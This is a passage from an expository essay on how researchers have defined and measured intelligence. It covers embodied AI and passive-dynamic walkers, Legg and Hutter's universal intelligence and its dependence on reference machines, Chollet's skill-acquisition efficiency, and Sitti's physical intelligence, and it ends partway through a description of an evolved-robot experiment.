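*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that even researchers who want complete agents in real environments don't need robots. They can use an operating system or a database as the environment, which makes experiments cheaper and easier to repeat.

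### What "embodied" means

That reply separates having a body from being situated in an environment, which Brooks's robots had combined. A definition in use by 2015 includes both and adds the coupling between them. It describes embodied intelligence as the computational approach to designing and understanding intelligent behaviour in embodied and situated agents. The approach considers the strict coupling between agent and environment, within the constraints of the agent's body, senses, motor system and brain.

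An agent has a body in this sense if it has physical sensors and parts that move. It is situated if it acts in surroundings that directly affect what it does. It is tightly coupled to those surroundings if its movements and what it senses continually change each other. Herbert meets all three conditions. A factory robot that repeats a preset path has a body but only loose coupling, since it hardly senses anything. A program that manages files on a busy computer can be situated and tightly coupled without having a body of its own.

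The definition describes a way of doing research and uses the phrase "intelligent behaviour" without explaining it. It therefore helps a researcher decide what to study, but not which of two robots is more intelligent.

Even the word "embodied" had no agreed meaning, as Ziemke complained in *Embodied AI as Science*. At a workshop on embodied AI, one speaker argued that mathematical thought is embodied because it grows out of bodily experience. Right after that, another participant said that an air traffic controller's work is not embodied, presumably because the controller hardly moves. The two claims rest on opposite views of the mind, but nobody at the workshop reacted to the contradiction until much later.

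Ziemke used a scale from the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez to distinguish the possible meanings of embodiment. *Trivial embodiment* is the view, which few scientists deny, that minds depend on the biological structures that sustain them. *Material embodiment* adds that an account of perception and movement must include the body's real-time interaction with its environment, but it still allows higher thought to be treated as computation. *Full embodiment* extends the body's role to all human thought, including language and mathematics. The workshop speaker's claim about mathematics requires full embodiment, but the remark about the air traffic controller is compatible with material embodiment.

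Ziemke thought many researchers overstated the importance of a physical body and did not take embodied cognition seriously enough. Chairs and tables are physical, but probably nobody thinks this makes them intelligent. A group in Toronto ran traditional symbolic reasoning on real robots, yet few embodied AI researchers would have called its work embodied AI. A group at Berkeley modelled how language grows out of bodily experience, but saw no need for robots. Neither the use of robots nor the embodied theory of mind defined the field as it existed, and Ziemke thought it risked being defined only by its opposition to traditional AI. He preferred the stronger reading of embodiment, but mainly asked researchers to specify which reading they meant.

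### How a body can walk without a controller

Pfeifer, Iida and Gomez also regarded "intelligence requires a body" as the trivial meaning of embodiment. They were more interested in how physical processes in the body relate to information processing in the brain, a subject they called morphological computation. According to *The implications of embodiment for behavior and cognition* (2012), morphological computation occurs when a body's shape and materials perform functions that people normally attribute to the brain or controller.

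The usual example is the passive walker, which the engineer Tad McGeer developed in the late 1980s. It has legs and joints but no motors, sensors or computer, and it walks down a gentle slope. At each step, the body tips forward over the standing leg while the other leg swings from the hip like a pendulum. In walkers with knees, the swinging leg bends to help the foot clear the ground, then straightens before it lands. The legs then change roles. Their length and weight determine how fast they swing, so the designer must choose both to bring the foot forward in time to catch the falling body.

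McGeer's best-known design had an inner and an outer pair of legs to stop it from falling sideways. In *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees*, Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) described the first passive-dynamic walker with knees and only two legs.

Gravity and the impact of the feet also keep the walker's speed steady. Suppose every footfall removes a fifth of the walker's energy of motion and every step down the slope adds 2 units. At 10 units the walker loses 2 and gains 2, so its speed stays the same. If a push raises its energy to 15, it loses 3 and gains 2, which leaves 14, and after the next step it has 13.2. Its energy gradually returns to 10 without the walker measuring or controlling its speed. On level ground nothing replaces the lost energy, so the walker stops.

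### Walkers and Asimo compared

Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005) showed that the gait doesn't depend on a slope. They built three robots at Cornell, Delft and MIT on the same principle, with small power sources in place of gravity. In the Cornell robot, electric motors and springs extend one ankle when the opposite foot hits the ground. The hip has no motor and the knees have only latches. The Cornell and Delft robots sense only contact with the ground, and their controllers send only on/off signals, once per step.

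To compare machines of different sizes, the paper uses the cost of transport:

cost of transport = energy used / (weight × distance)

The units cancel, which leaves a plain number. The Cornell robot has a mass of 13 kg, so it weighs about 128 newtons. It walks at 0.4 metres per second and uses 11 watts, which gives 11 / (128 × 0.4), or about 0.2. A second version of the figure includes only the mechanical work of the motors or muscles, to separate the design of the body and controller from the efficiency of the motors. For a passive walker on a slope, this second figure is the height lost divided by the distance walked.

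| Walker | Cost, all energy | Cost, mechanical work only |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Delft robot | Not given | 0.08 |
| MIT robot | Not given | At least 0.02 |
| Honda's Asimo | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Asimo, a humanoid robot that controlled every joint throughout the movement, used about 16 times as much energy per unit of weight and distance as the Cornell robot. The Cornell robot's motors never act as brakes. Andy Ruina, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the motors in other robots are "fighting themselves".

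The figure for Asimo is a rough estimate that Collins and colleagues calculated from Honda's data on the robot's weight, top speed and battery, which lasted about half an hour. Those data give about 3.4 instead of 3.2, and the mechanical figure also assumes that half the energy was lost between battery and joints. These uncertainties are far too small to explain a sixteenfold difference. A bigger problem for the comparison is that Asimo could do more. It could kick balls and climb stairs, while the new walkers could not climb stairs. Humanoids have since become more efficient. In 2015 one called DURUS walked 3.9 km in a day at an average cost of transport of 1.61, about half of Asimo's figure but still eight times a human's.

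### Measuring the body's contribution

Cost of transport measures how efficiently a robot walks, but not how much of the walking is due to its body. Zahedi and Ay tried to measure that share in *Quantifying Morphological Computation* (2013). They defined morphological computation as the contribution to behaviour that comes from the body and environment and cannot be assigned to a nervous system or controller.

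In their model, *W* is the present state of the world, *A* is the signal the controller sends to the motors, and *W′* is the state of the world a moment later. "World" covers the robot's own body as well as its surroundings. They proposed two scores:

action score = 1 − *I*(*W′*; *A* | *W*) / ln *n*

world score = *I*(*W′*; *W* | *A*) / ln *n*

The term *I*(*W′*; *A* | *W*) measures how much the controller's signal helps predict the next state when the present state is already known. The world score swaps *W* and *A*. Dividing by log *n*, where *n* is the number of possible states, keeps both scores between 0 and 1. The action score starts at 1 and falls as the controller's influence grows, while the world score starts at 0 and rises with the influence of the body and environment.

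Suppose a leg has two positions, forward and back, and spends half its time in each. If the controller sends random signals that have no effect and the leg stays where it is, both scores are 1. If the leg instead always moves to the position the signal specifies, both are 0. But if the controller reads the leg's position and always sends the matching signal, the position and the signal carry the same information, so neither adds anything to the other. The action score is then 1 and the world score is 0.

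The same conflict appeared when Zahedi and Ay simulated a pendulum that a controller had to keep turning clockwise. They designed the test to cover the range between a passive walker and Asimo, and calculated the scores from sensor readings because a robot cannot observe the complete state of the world. When the controller corrected only large errors, it stopped intervening after about two seconds, and momentum kept the pendulum turning. The action scores were near 1, and the world scores reached their highest value in the experiment, about 0.54. When the controller intervened at every moment and its sensor was free of noise, the world scores fell almost to 0, as expected, but the action scores stayed near 1. Zahedi and Ay called both results equally valid for the time being.

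They traced the conflict to the boundary between body and controller. In a thought experiment by Valentino Braitenberg, a small vehicle steers towards or away from light because wires connect its two light sensors directly to its two motors. Its action score is 1 and its world score is 0. The world score is right if the wires count as a controller, and the action score is right if they count as part of the body, but the formulas don't specify which they are.

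Later papers revised the measures without agreeing on a replacement. *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop* (2015) argues that the quantity used for the world score can be positive even when the controller has more influence than the world. It proposes counting only the information about the next state that the present state provides but the controller's signal does not. *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping* (2015) subtracts the complexity of the controller from the complexity of the behaviour. Zahedi and Ay had rejected measures based on controller complexity because a passive walker has no controller.

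None of these scores measures intelligence. Zahedi and Ay state that their scores do not capture the complexity or quality of a behaviour, and a stone rolling downhill gets a perfect action score because it has no controller. Since "world" includes the surroundings, the scores also cannot separate the legs' contribution from the slope's.

### The walker that solves one problem

Someone who thinks intelligence is a matter of computation can accept all of this and still deny that a passive walker is intelligent. The walker solves one problem under narrow conditions, and Zahedi and Ay note that a change to its mechanics or to the slope stops it from walking. A computer that has calculated a gait can play chess if someone loads another program, but an engineer has to rebuild the walker to make it do something else. On this view, the intelligence belongs to the engineer who found the right proportions.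 Adding motors has not removed these limits. In *Control based on passive dynamic walking*, Bhounsule (2017) concludes that robots of this type are energy-efficient but have shown limited stability, robustness and versatility.

The best answer comes from the MIT robot that Collins and colleagues describe, which learned to walk on level ground. Its controller had 35 adjustable parameters. The robot changed them slightly at random with each step, measured whether it walked better, and adjusted them accordingly. It usually learned to walk in about ten minutes, or 600 steps, without practice in simulation. It could then start, stop, steer and walk backwards, and it kept adapting as it crossed bricks, tiles and carpet. Earlier two-legged robots had needed either a prohibitive number of simulated trials or ready-made movements. A suitable body can therefore do more than save energy, because it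 can also make a controller much easier to learn. But the robot's flexibility came from its reprogrammable controller, as the computationalist would expect.

Some researchers in embodied intelligence also came to doubt that "computation" was the right word for what a body does. Müller and Hoffmann (2017), in *What Is Morphological Computation?*, found that a body's contribution is rarely computational in any useful sense. More often, its shape makes control or perception easier. The passive walker is an example for control, and Hoffmann (2025), in *The body is not there to compute*, calls it "pure physics walking". Robohub's *Why intelligence requires both body and brain* (2014) gives an example for perception. Sound reaches a cricket's ears through tubes in its body, where the waves strengthen or cancel one another depending on their direction. Without the tubes, the cricket's neurons would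 have to work out the direction from tiny differences in arrival time. Müller and Hoffmann keep "morphological computation" for the rare cases in which someone actually uses a body to calculate. Füchslin, Dzyakanchuk and colleagues, in *Morphological computation and morphological control*, define the term differently, as the use of a system's shape, materials and dynamics to make a computation more efficient.

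### What embodied researchers can compare

Embodied researchers can compare machines that perform the same task if they agree on what to measure. They can use cost of transport to compare walkers of any size, and the time a robot needs to learn a gait can show whether one body is easier to control than another. Zahedi and Ay's scores can also compare two versions of one robot if the sensors, the task and the boundary between body and controller stay the same. Between different robots, a higher score may reflect only a different boundary or a different way of dividing sensor readings into states.

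These measures do not produce a ranking by intelligence. The Cornell robot uses energy more efficiently than Asimo but can do fewer things, and the definition of embodied intelligence gives no way to weigh an ability such as climbing stairs against energy efficiency. A chess program cannot be included in the comparison because it has no weight to carry and no distance to cover. Even among walkers, equal scores do not indicate equal intelligence, since the Cornell robot and a human both have a cost of transport of about 0.2.

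## Two formal definitions that apply to any machine, 2007 to 2019

Cost of transport can rank walkers and an IQ test can rank people, but neither can compare a walker with a chess program. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who study the theory of machine learning, wanted one scale for every kind of agent, from a fly to a learning algorithm. They began by collecting existing definitions of intelligence.

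### What 71 definitions have in common

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* contains 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Many of the psychologists list mental faculties such as memory, judgement and imagination. Several also tie intelligence to culture. Howard Gardner, for example, defined it as the ability to solve problems or create products "valued within one or more cultural settings". The AI researchers pay more attention to results. The word "goal" appears in nine of their 18 definitions but in only two of the psychologists' 35. None of the AI researchers mentions culture, but a few mention limited resources, such as time or computation.

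Legg and Hutter found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these by defining intelligence as how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

Legg and Hutter's definition is closer to the AI researchers' list than to the psychologists'. They left out memory and judgement because they regarded such faculties as means of success, and a machine might succeed by means that people do not have. Some of the listed definitions do not fit theirs at all. Hans Eysenck, for example, counted the anatomy and physiology of the brain as one kind of intelligence. Legg and Hutter accepted that no definition is objectively correct, but thought that some are more concise, precise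 and general than others.

### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their sentence into an equation. They needed exact meanings for "agent", "environment" and "goal".

An agent is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and produces the next action, or a probability for each possible action. An environment is a rule that takes the same history and produces an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The two take turns. The agent can work in any way inside, so it could be a program or a person pressing keys.

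In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, always guessing one head is right half the time, while always guessing two is right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a better agent detects this after a few rounds and changes its guess.

A tester gives the agent a goal through rewards rather than instructions. A dog or a simple learning program can't understand an explanation of a goal, but a trainer can reward it for the right behaviour. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what it has to do to get it. A tester can therefore set the same agent any number of different goals by changing the environment.

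Which of two agents scores higher can also depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. The explorer trails 36 to 90 after 100 rounds but leads 936 to 900 after 1,000. To avoid choosing a cut-off, Legg and Hutter admitted only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, however long they run. Each environment then has its own balance between early and late rewards. An agent's value in an environment is its expected total reward there, which lies between 0 and 1.

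### Weighting environments by their simplicity

A computer could simulate infinitely many environments, so a plain average over them is impossible. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple environments, which they identified by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes an environment. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits themselves will produce them.

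The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is then

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's value in environment *μ*, and the sum runs over all the admitted environments. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

The weights represent Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests rely on it too. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10 if each number is twice its position *k*, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Testers mark 10 as correct because its rule is simpler. An agent that favors simple explanations will sometimes be wrong, but with these weights it should do well on average.

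Legg and Hutter compared several agents by argument, without calculating their scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has a very low universal intelligence. It earns a high reward in chess, but chess is fairly complex and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue fails at almost everything else. It scores lower than a crude program that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation, because such a program can exploit some regularity in almost any environment.

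An agent that plans scores higher still. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and slide down in the next round for one about 16 times as large. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with its history, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can carry out this calculation, so nobody can build AIXI. Legg and Hutter did not know how humans would score, but they thought people might score lower than some learning algorithms because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

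Under this definition, Newell and Simon's chess program counts as slightly intelligent, and no one has to ask about its symbols. The definition also avoids the circularity of Boring's definition. Legg and Hutter compared intelligence to randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter therefore wanted to define intelligence first and improve the tests afterwards.

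### How a change of language reverses a ranking

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so *K* must be defined relative to a fixed language. Theorists fix the language by choosing a universal Turing machine, called the reference machine, to run the programs.

Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. In one language, A has a complexity of 1 and B has a complexity of 3, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. In another language, the complexities are swapped. Agent X scores 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B, while Agent Y scores 0.4 in A and a perfect 1.0 in B.

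| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Language in which A is simpler | 0.9/2 + 0.2/8 = 0.475 | 0.4/2 + 1.0/8 = 0.325 |
| Language in which B is simpler | 0.9/8 + 0.2/2 = 0.2125 | 0.4/8 + 1.0/2 = 0.55 |

X is more intelligent in the first language and Y in the second, although neither agent has changed its behaviour.

The choice of programming language can greatly change the weights in Υ because *K* is an exponent in the formula. A change of two bits in *K*, as in the example, multiplies or divides a weight by four, and a change of ten bits does so by about a thousand. Mathematicians usually regard the choice of language as harmless because a program in one language will run in another with a translator added, so switching languages changes *K* by no more than the translator's length. For a string with a complexity of a billion bits, a translator of a thousand bits hardly matters.

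The environments that most affect an agent's score are also those whose complexity is small compared with a translator's. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet those at or below 100 almost completely determine the score. It proposes another way to compare agents but acknowledges that this method is even harder to compute.

Legg and Hutter knew that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple, and they found that the ranking of their own simple examples was not very sensitive to the choice of machine. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, one can choose a reference machine that brings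 its score as close to the maximum as one likes. AIXI built for one reference machine can also score almost zero on another.

The proof about AIXI uses an environment in which the first action determines all later rewards. One action leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever, and any other leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever. Leike and Hutter make AIXI's first action the one that leads to hell, and choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999. To give a high score to an agent that does nothing, they use an environment that sends an agent to hell as soon as it does something.

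Leike and Hutter also showed that no agent does at least as well in every environment as a rival that acts differently. For any agent, they can construct a computable environment that rewards what it does and punishes the rival. A suitable choice of weights on the environments can therefore reverse any ranking. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective" unless there is an independent reason to prefer one reference machine.

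The best reply is that these machines are rigged. Leike and Hutter called them unnatural, and the proofs don't refute the 2007 expectation that simple, ordinary machines would mostly agree. But nobody has managed to define "natural". Markus Müller tried in 2010, hoping to derive a unique weighting of universal machines from how easily they can simulate one another, but he found that no such weighting exists. Another idea is to allow only machines that need only a short translator to and from some standard machine. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), repeats the objection that someone then has to choose the standard machine. The two-environment example also suggests that when two agents have different strengths, a difference of two bits is enough without any rigging.

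### Tests that can be carried out

A second problem is that *K* is uncomputable, meaning that no program can find the shortest description of every environment. A tester can therefore only approximate Υ, for example by generating a finite sample of environments and replacing *K* with something computable. One candidate is a measure by Leonid Levin that accounts for a program's running time as well as its length.

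José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, had already used Levin's measure in the C-Test, a set of letter puzzles from the late 1990s. The sequence "a, d, g, j" continues with "m" and has a complexity of 9. The sequence "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" continues with "g" and has a complexity of 12, because it alternates between two series, one going backwards through the alphabet and the other going forwards and skipping every other letter. Each puzzle has one explanation that is much simpler than the others, so the answer depends less on the language. Legg and Hutter considered people's results on the test reasonable. Their main criticism was that test-takers only make predictions and never have to act and deal with the consequences.

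Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, combined the two approaches in an "anytime" test intended for any biological or artificial system, now or in the future. They explain in their slides that testing gets harder the less the tester knows about the subject. A fixed set of tasks might be too easy for one subject and too hard for another, and a fixed time limit might suit a computer but not an ape. Their test therefore adapts to the subject. According to *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the web page of their anYnt project, it should quickly find the subject's approximate level and then refine the estimate for as long as the tester allows. The tester can stop at any point and still have a score, and New Atlas reports that the tester can also resume later.

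This makes it practical to test interactive behaviour, but the results still depend on the language used to describe the environments. Environments that are easy to describe in that language will turn up more often or count for more.

### Chollet's objection to measuring skill

François Chollet, a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a task, either by building in knowledge of the task or by giving the system unlimited practice. A high score on existing measures is therefore weak evidence of how the system would cope with something new.

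His main example was OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. After training on 45,000 years of play, it beat some of the best human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players well below champion level found within days how to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet used the same reasoning to explain why people stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. Some AI researchers have long complained that critics move the goalposts in this way, but Chollet thought the critics were partly right. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, using an ability that would also have let them learn many other skills. A chess program shows only that its programmers had such an ability. This is also an answer to the Dartmouth proposal,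 which counted a machine's behaviour as intelligent if people would call the same behaviour intelligent in a human.

In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account priors, experience and generalization difficulty. Priors are what the system knows about a task before training, and experience is the relevant information it receives during training. Generalization difficulty measures how far the task goes beyond what the training situations require.

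### How the formula works

Chollet separates the system that learns from the program it produces. In the case of a neural network, the intelligent system is the procedure that builds and trains the network. The trained network is a "skill program", which has skill but no intelligence. When systems reach different levels of skill, his formula for intelligence is

*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* × *Θ* × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

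*Θ* is the highest skill the system can reach on a task, and *ω* is the value the person making the comparison places on that skill. *P* stands for priors, *E* for experience and *GD* for generalization difficulty. The sum runs over the possible courses of training *C* that bring the system to its highest skill, each weighted by its probability *p*(*C*). A system that only sometimes learns the task therefore gets a lower score.

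To measure the three remaining quantities, Chollet uses Kolmogorov complexity again, which he writes as *H*. He also uses *H*(*S* | *x*), the length of the shortest program that produces *S* when it has *x* to work with. Let *S* be the shortest program that performs the task at the required level. Then:

*P* = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | initial system)] / *H*(*S*)

*E* = Σ [*H*(*S* | system) − *H*(*S* | system, new data)] / *H*(*S*), summed over the steps of training

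*GD* = *H*(*S* | *T*, initial system) / *H*(*S*)

*T* is the shortest program that would have done as well as possible on the training situations.

If *S* is 100 bits long and the untrained system already contains 20 of those bits, its priors are 0.2. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts, so a system with an encyclopedia in its memory has almost no priors for a puzzle about shapes.

Information counts as experience only if it is relevant and still new to the system. If a fast learner absorbs everything useful in the first 10 steps of a course and a slow learner needs all 100, the last 90 steps add only to the slow learner's experience. The total can exceed 1 because the slow learner has to receive the same information repeatedly.

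Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that is missing from both the initial system and the best short program for the training situations. Chollet describes it as the share that these "explain", but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained, which is also what his argument requires. If that program works equally well after training, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

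He illustrates this with points on a line. During training, a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if greater than zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets −0.1 right, since −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75.

Legg and Hutter chose their weights to reward agents that act on the simplest explanation of the past, but Chollet's measure excludes tasks where doing so is enough to succeed.

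### More skill and less intelligence

Suppose two systems with the same priors learn the same task, and each has only one possible course of training. One trains on an enormous number of examples and becomes very good at the task. The other trains on only a few and becomes fairly good. The first row of the table combines skill with the value placed on it.

| | Heavily trained system | Quick learner |
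|---|---|---|
| Value × skill | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience | 8.8 | 0.8 |
| Chollet's score | 0.9 × 0.2 / 9 = 0.02 | 0.6 × 0.5 / 1 = 0.3 |

The heavily trained system is 50% better at the task, but the quick learner is 15 times as intelligent by Chollet's formula. Most of the difference comes from the heavily trained system's greater experience. That system also has a lower generalization difficulty, because its training covered most of the situations that came up later. Even with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, its intelligence score would be only 0.05.

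Chollet himself recommended a slightly different comparison: choose a skill level that both systems can reach, then measure how much experience each needs to reach it. He thought efficiency was not really comparable between systems with vastly different skill. The heavily trained system would still lose unless it had reached the quick learner's level almost as fast and made little use of the rest of its training.

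Legg and Hutter's measure can rank the other system higher. It rewards fast learning during the test, since an agent that learns slowly collects less reward, but it does not account for what happened before the test. If both systems enter in their trained state and this task is the environment, the heavily trained system earns more reward and scores higher. Whether training counts as part of the agent or as a resource used to produce it is a matter of definition that no measurement of the two systems can settle.

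### Human tasks or all tasks

The two definitions also differ on which tasks belong in the comparison. Legg and Hutter included every computable environment to avoid favouring any species or culture. Chollet rejected a single absolute scale. He compared intelligence to physical fitness, which helps with running, swimming and climbing but is of no use on the surface of Venus. In his view, human intelligence is also specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, a problem that looks much the same, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. He therefore thought a test of general intelligence should use tasks that matter to humans, and his *ω* lets the person making the comparison choose them.

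Legg and Hutter's measure also requires a choice of what to count most, as Leike and Hutter's result shows, so using a list of tasks is less arbitrary by comparison than it seems. In Legg and Hutter's measure, that choice is the reference machine, which is harder to notice and to argue about than a list of tasks.

Chollet's formula also depends on the choice of programming language. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, takes a task whose generalization difficulty is 1/100 and moves to a language in which every program is a million bits longer. The difficulty becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, so a task that required little generalization now appears to depend almost entirely on it. Fixing one language would make the values consistent, but they would still be uncomputable. Gurevich also notes that no computable function can stay within a fixed distance of *H*. He finds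 the formalism unconvincing but doesn't think Chollet's approach depends on it, since the idea of efficient learning makes sense without the equations.

Chollet's own test makes little direct use of them. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the first in a series that now includes ARC-AGI-3, has 1,000 puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must apply the rule to a new grid and gets three attempts. Chollet limited experience by giving few examples and keeping 200 of the puzzles private. He limited priors to ideas that humans seem to have from birth or soon after, such as objects, small numbers, simple geometry and the pursuit of goals. At least one of three people with high IQs solved each puzzle.

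An ARC score is the share of puzzles solved, so it measures skill. It indicates efficiency only if the test-takers had similar priors and experience, and the score does not show whether they did. Chollet acknowledged that he had not yet measured the puzzles' generalization difficulty or shown that ARC has what psychologists call predictive validity, meaning that success on the puzzles predicts success at other things.

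### What the definitions leave out

Legg and Hutter deliberately left computational efficiency out of their definition. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. They accepted that a gigantic table of ready-made answers would be highly intelligent if it worked in enough environments. Under their definition, understanding and consciousness count only if they improve performance.

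Chollet would give such a table almost no credit, since all its answers are priors. But his definition also leaves out computing power, along with time, energy and the risks a system takes while learning. A system that needs a month of calculation to learn from three examples scores the same as one that needs a second. Chollet thought information efficiency was the most useful kind to study first and suggested that others could add the rest.

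Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, raised a more basic objection when Gurevich asked him about Chollet's definition. He granted that Chollet has a model, but asked "what real world phenomenon" it corresponds to. Chollet had written that many definitions of intelligence may be valid, and that his was meant to give AI research a useful direction. That answers the charge that his definition is wrong, but it doesn't give people who use the word differently a reason to adopt his meaning.

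Both definitions describe a system by the signals it receives and the responses it gives, and largely leave out its body. A passive walker receives no signals and chooses no actions, so neither measure can score it. If a controller walks well because its legs are well made, Legg and Hutter's formula counts the reward toward the controller's score. In Chollet's formula, good legs can make the task easier to learn, but there is no separate term for them. Neither measure counts the energy that the Cornell robot saves compared with Asimo.

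## Physical, neural, morphological and mechanical intelligence, 2020 to 2026

Engineers who design robot bodies need terms for what a good body contributes. Between April 2021 and October 2022, different groups published definitions of physical, morphological and mechanical intelligence, while machine learning researchers defined a field they called embodied AI. Companies and governments now use some of the same terms for large neural networks that control robots, which is nearly the opposite of what the engineers meant.

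### Sitti's division between body and brain

In *Physical intelligence as a new paradigm*, Sitti (2021) defined intelligence as the ability to perceive, control, act and learn continuously and automatically. He divided it into computational intelligence in the brain and physical intelligence, which he defined as the physical encoding of functions in the body. The functions he listed include sensing, movement, control, memory, logic, computation, adapting, learning and making decisions.

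One of Sitti's examples of control is the governor on James Watt's steam engines. Two balls on a rotating shaft swing outwards as the engine speeds up, and a linkage narrows the steam valve, which slows the engine. For memory, a springy beam that stays bent either up or down can store one bit. For decision-making, Sitti used the Venus flytrap. When an insect touches a hair on the leaf, calcium in the leaf rises briefly. If a second touch follows within 30 seconds, the trap snaps shut in about a tenth of a second. A single touch does not close the trap, so the plant is less likely to close when there is no prey.

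The governor senses, controls and acts but doesn't learn, so it has three of the four functions in Sitti's definition of intelligence. His best example of a body with all four is the slime mould, a single huge cell without neurons. It spreads branches in search of food, leaves a trail of slime where it has been, and pulls back the branches that found nothing, until only short routes between the pieces of food remain. Sitti counts this as learning. He knew of no machine that came close, and called the existing methods "very preliminary, partial and simplistic".

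Sitti avoided the term "body intelligence" because an octopus has a small brain in each arm as well as a central one. The arms are part of the body, but their neurons compute as a brain does. He therefore separates neurons and processors, wherever they are located, from everything else.

Sitti uses "neural intelligence" for the biological counterpart of CI, so animals have it and computers don't. In *Intelligence as Computation*, the roboticist Brock (2024) applies the term to any system that relies on neurons, biological or artificial, though Brock thinks all these labels make no sense when viewed together. An artificial neural network that reads handwritten digits has neural intelligence in Brock's usage but not in Sitti's.

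Sitti also distinguished physical intelligence, which concerns only what the body does, from embodied intelligence, which concerns how body, brain and environment work together.

### How the balance changes with size

Sitti argued that the smaller a machine is, the more it has to rely on its body. Robots measured in centimetres or metres can carry powerful computers, so a well-designed body mostly makes the computer's work easier, though it can occasionally replace the computer. For example, the Dutch artist Theo Jansen builds person-sized, wind-powered machines that walk across beaches and use only mechanical parts to detect the sea and turn away from it.

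At the scale of millimetres, body and computer matter about equally. An insect-sized flying robot has room for only a small processor and has very little power, so its designers build as many functions as possible into the hardware. For example, a tuned spring at the base of each wing can rotate the wing during every beat without a motor. The robot may also need a shell that survives crashes and sensors that filter their own signals.

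Micrometre-scale machines had no onboard computer or power supply when Sitti wrote, so their intelligence had to come only or mainly from their bodies. They have to get both energy and direction from their surroundings. Some microscopic swimmers are propelled by live bacteria. Certain bacteria move towards low-oxygen areas, such as the inside of tumours, so the swimmers they propel gather there and can release a drug.

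This claim is partly about technology, since Sitti wrote of limits "at the current technological stage", and a smaller computer would shift the balance towards computational intelligence. He also described physical intelligence as typically specialised and relatively simple, and computational intelligence as more general and complex, which grants much of what a computationalist would say about the passive walker.

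### Bodies that make learning easier

Sitti offered no way to measure physical intelligence. In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (2021), Gupta, Savarese and colleagues measured a related property they called morphological intelligence, which is how much a body helps its controller learn new tasks. This differs from morphological computation, which concerns the work a body does while it moves.

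The Stanford group evolved virtual animals in a physics simulator. Each had a round head and up to ten cylindrical limbs, with left and right sides that matched. The experiment went as follows:

1. A program generated 576 different bodies at random and gave each a neural network as its controller.
2. Each controller learned by trial and error over 5 million interactions with the environment. The average reward near the end of training was the body's fitness.
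3. The program drew four bodies at random, copied the fittest, and changed the copy slightly, for example by lengthening a limb or adding one.
4. The copy got a new, untrained controller and went through the same training. The oldest body then left the population.

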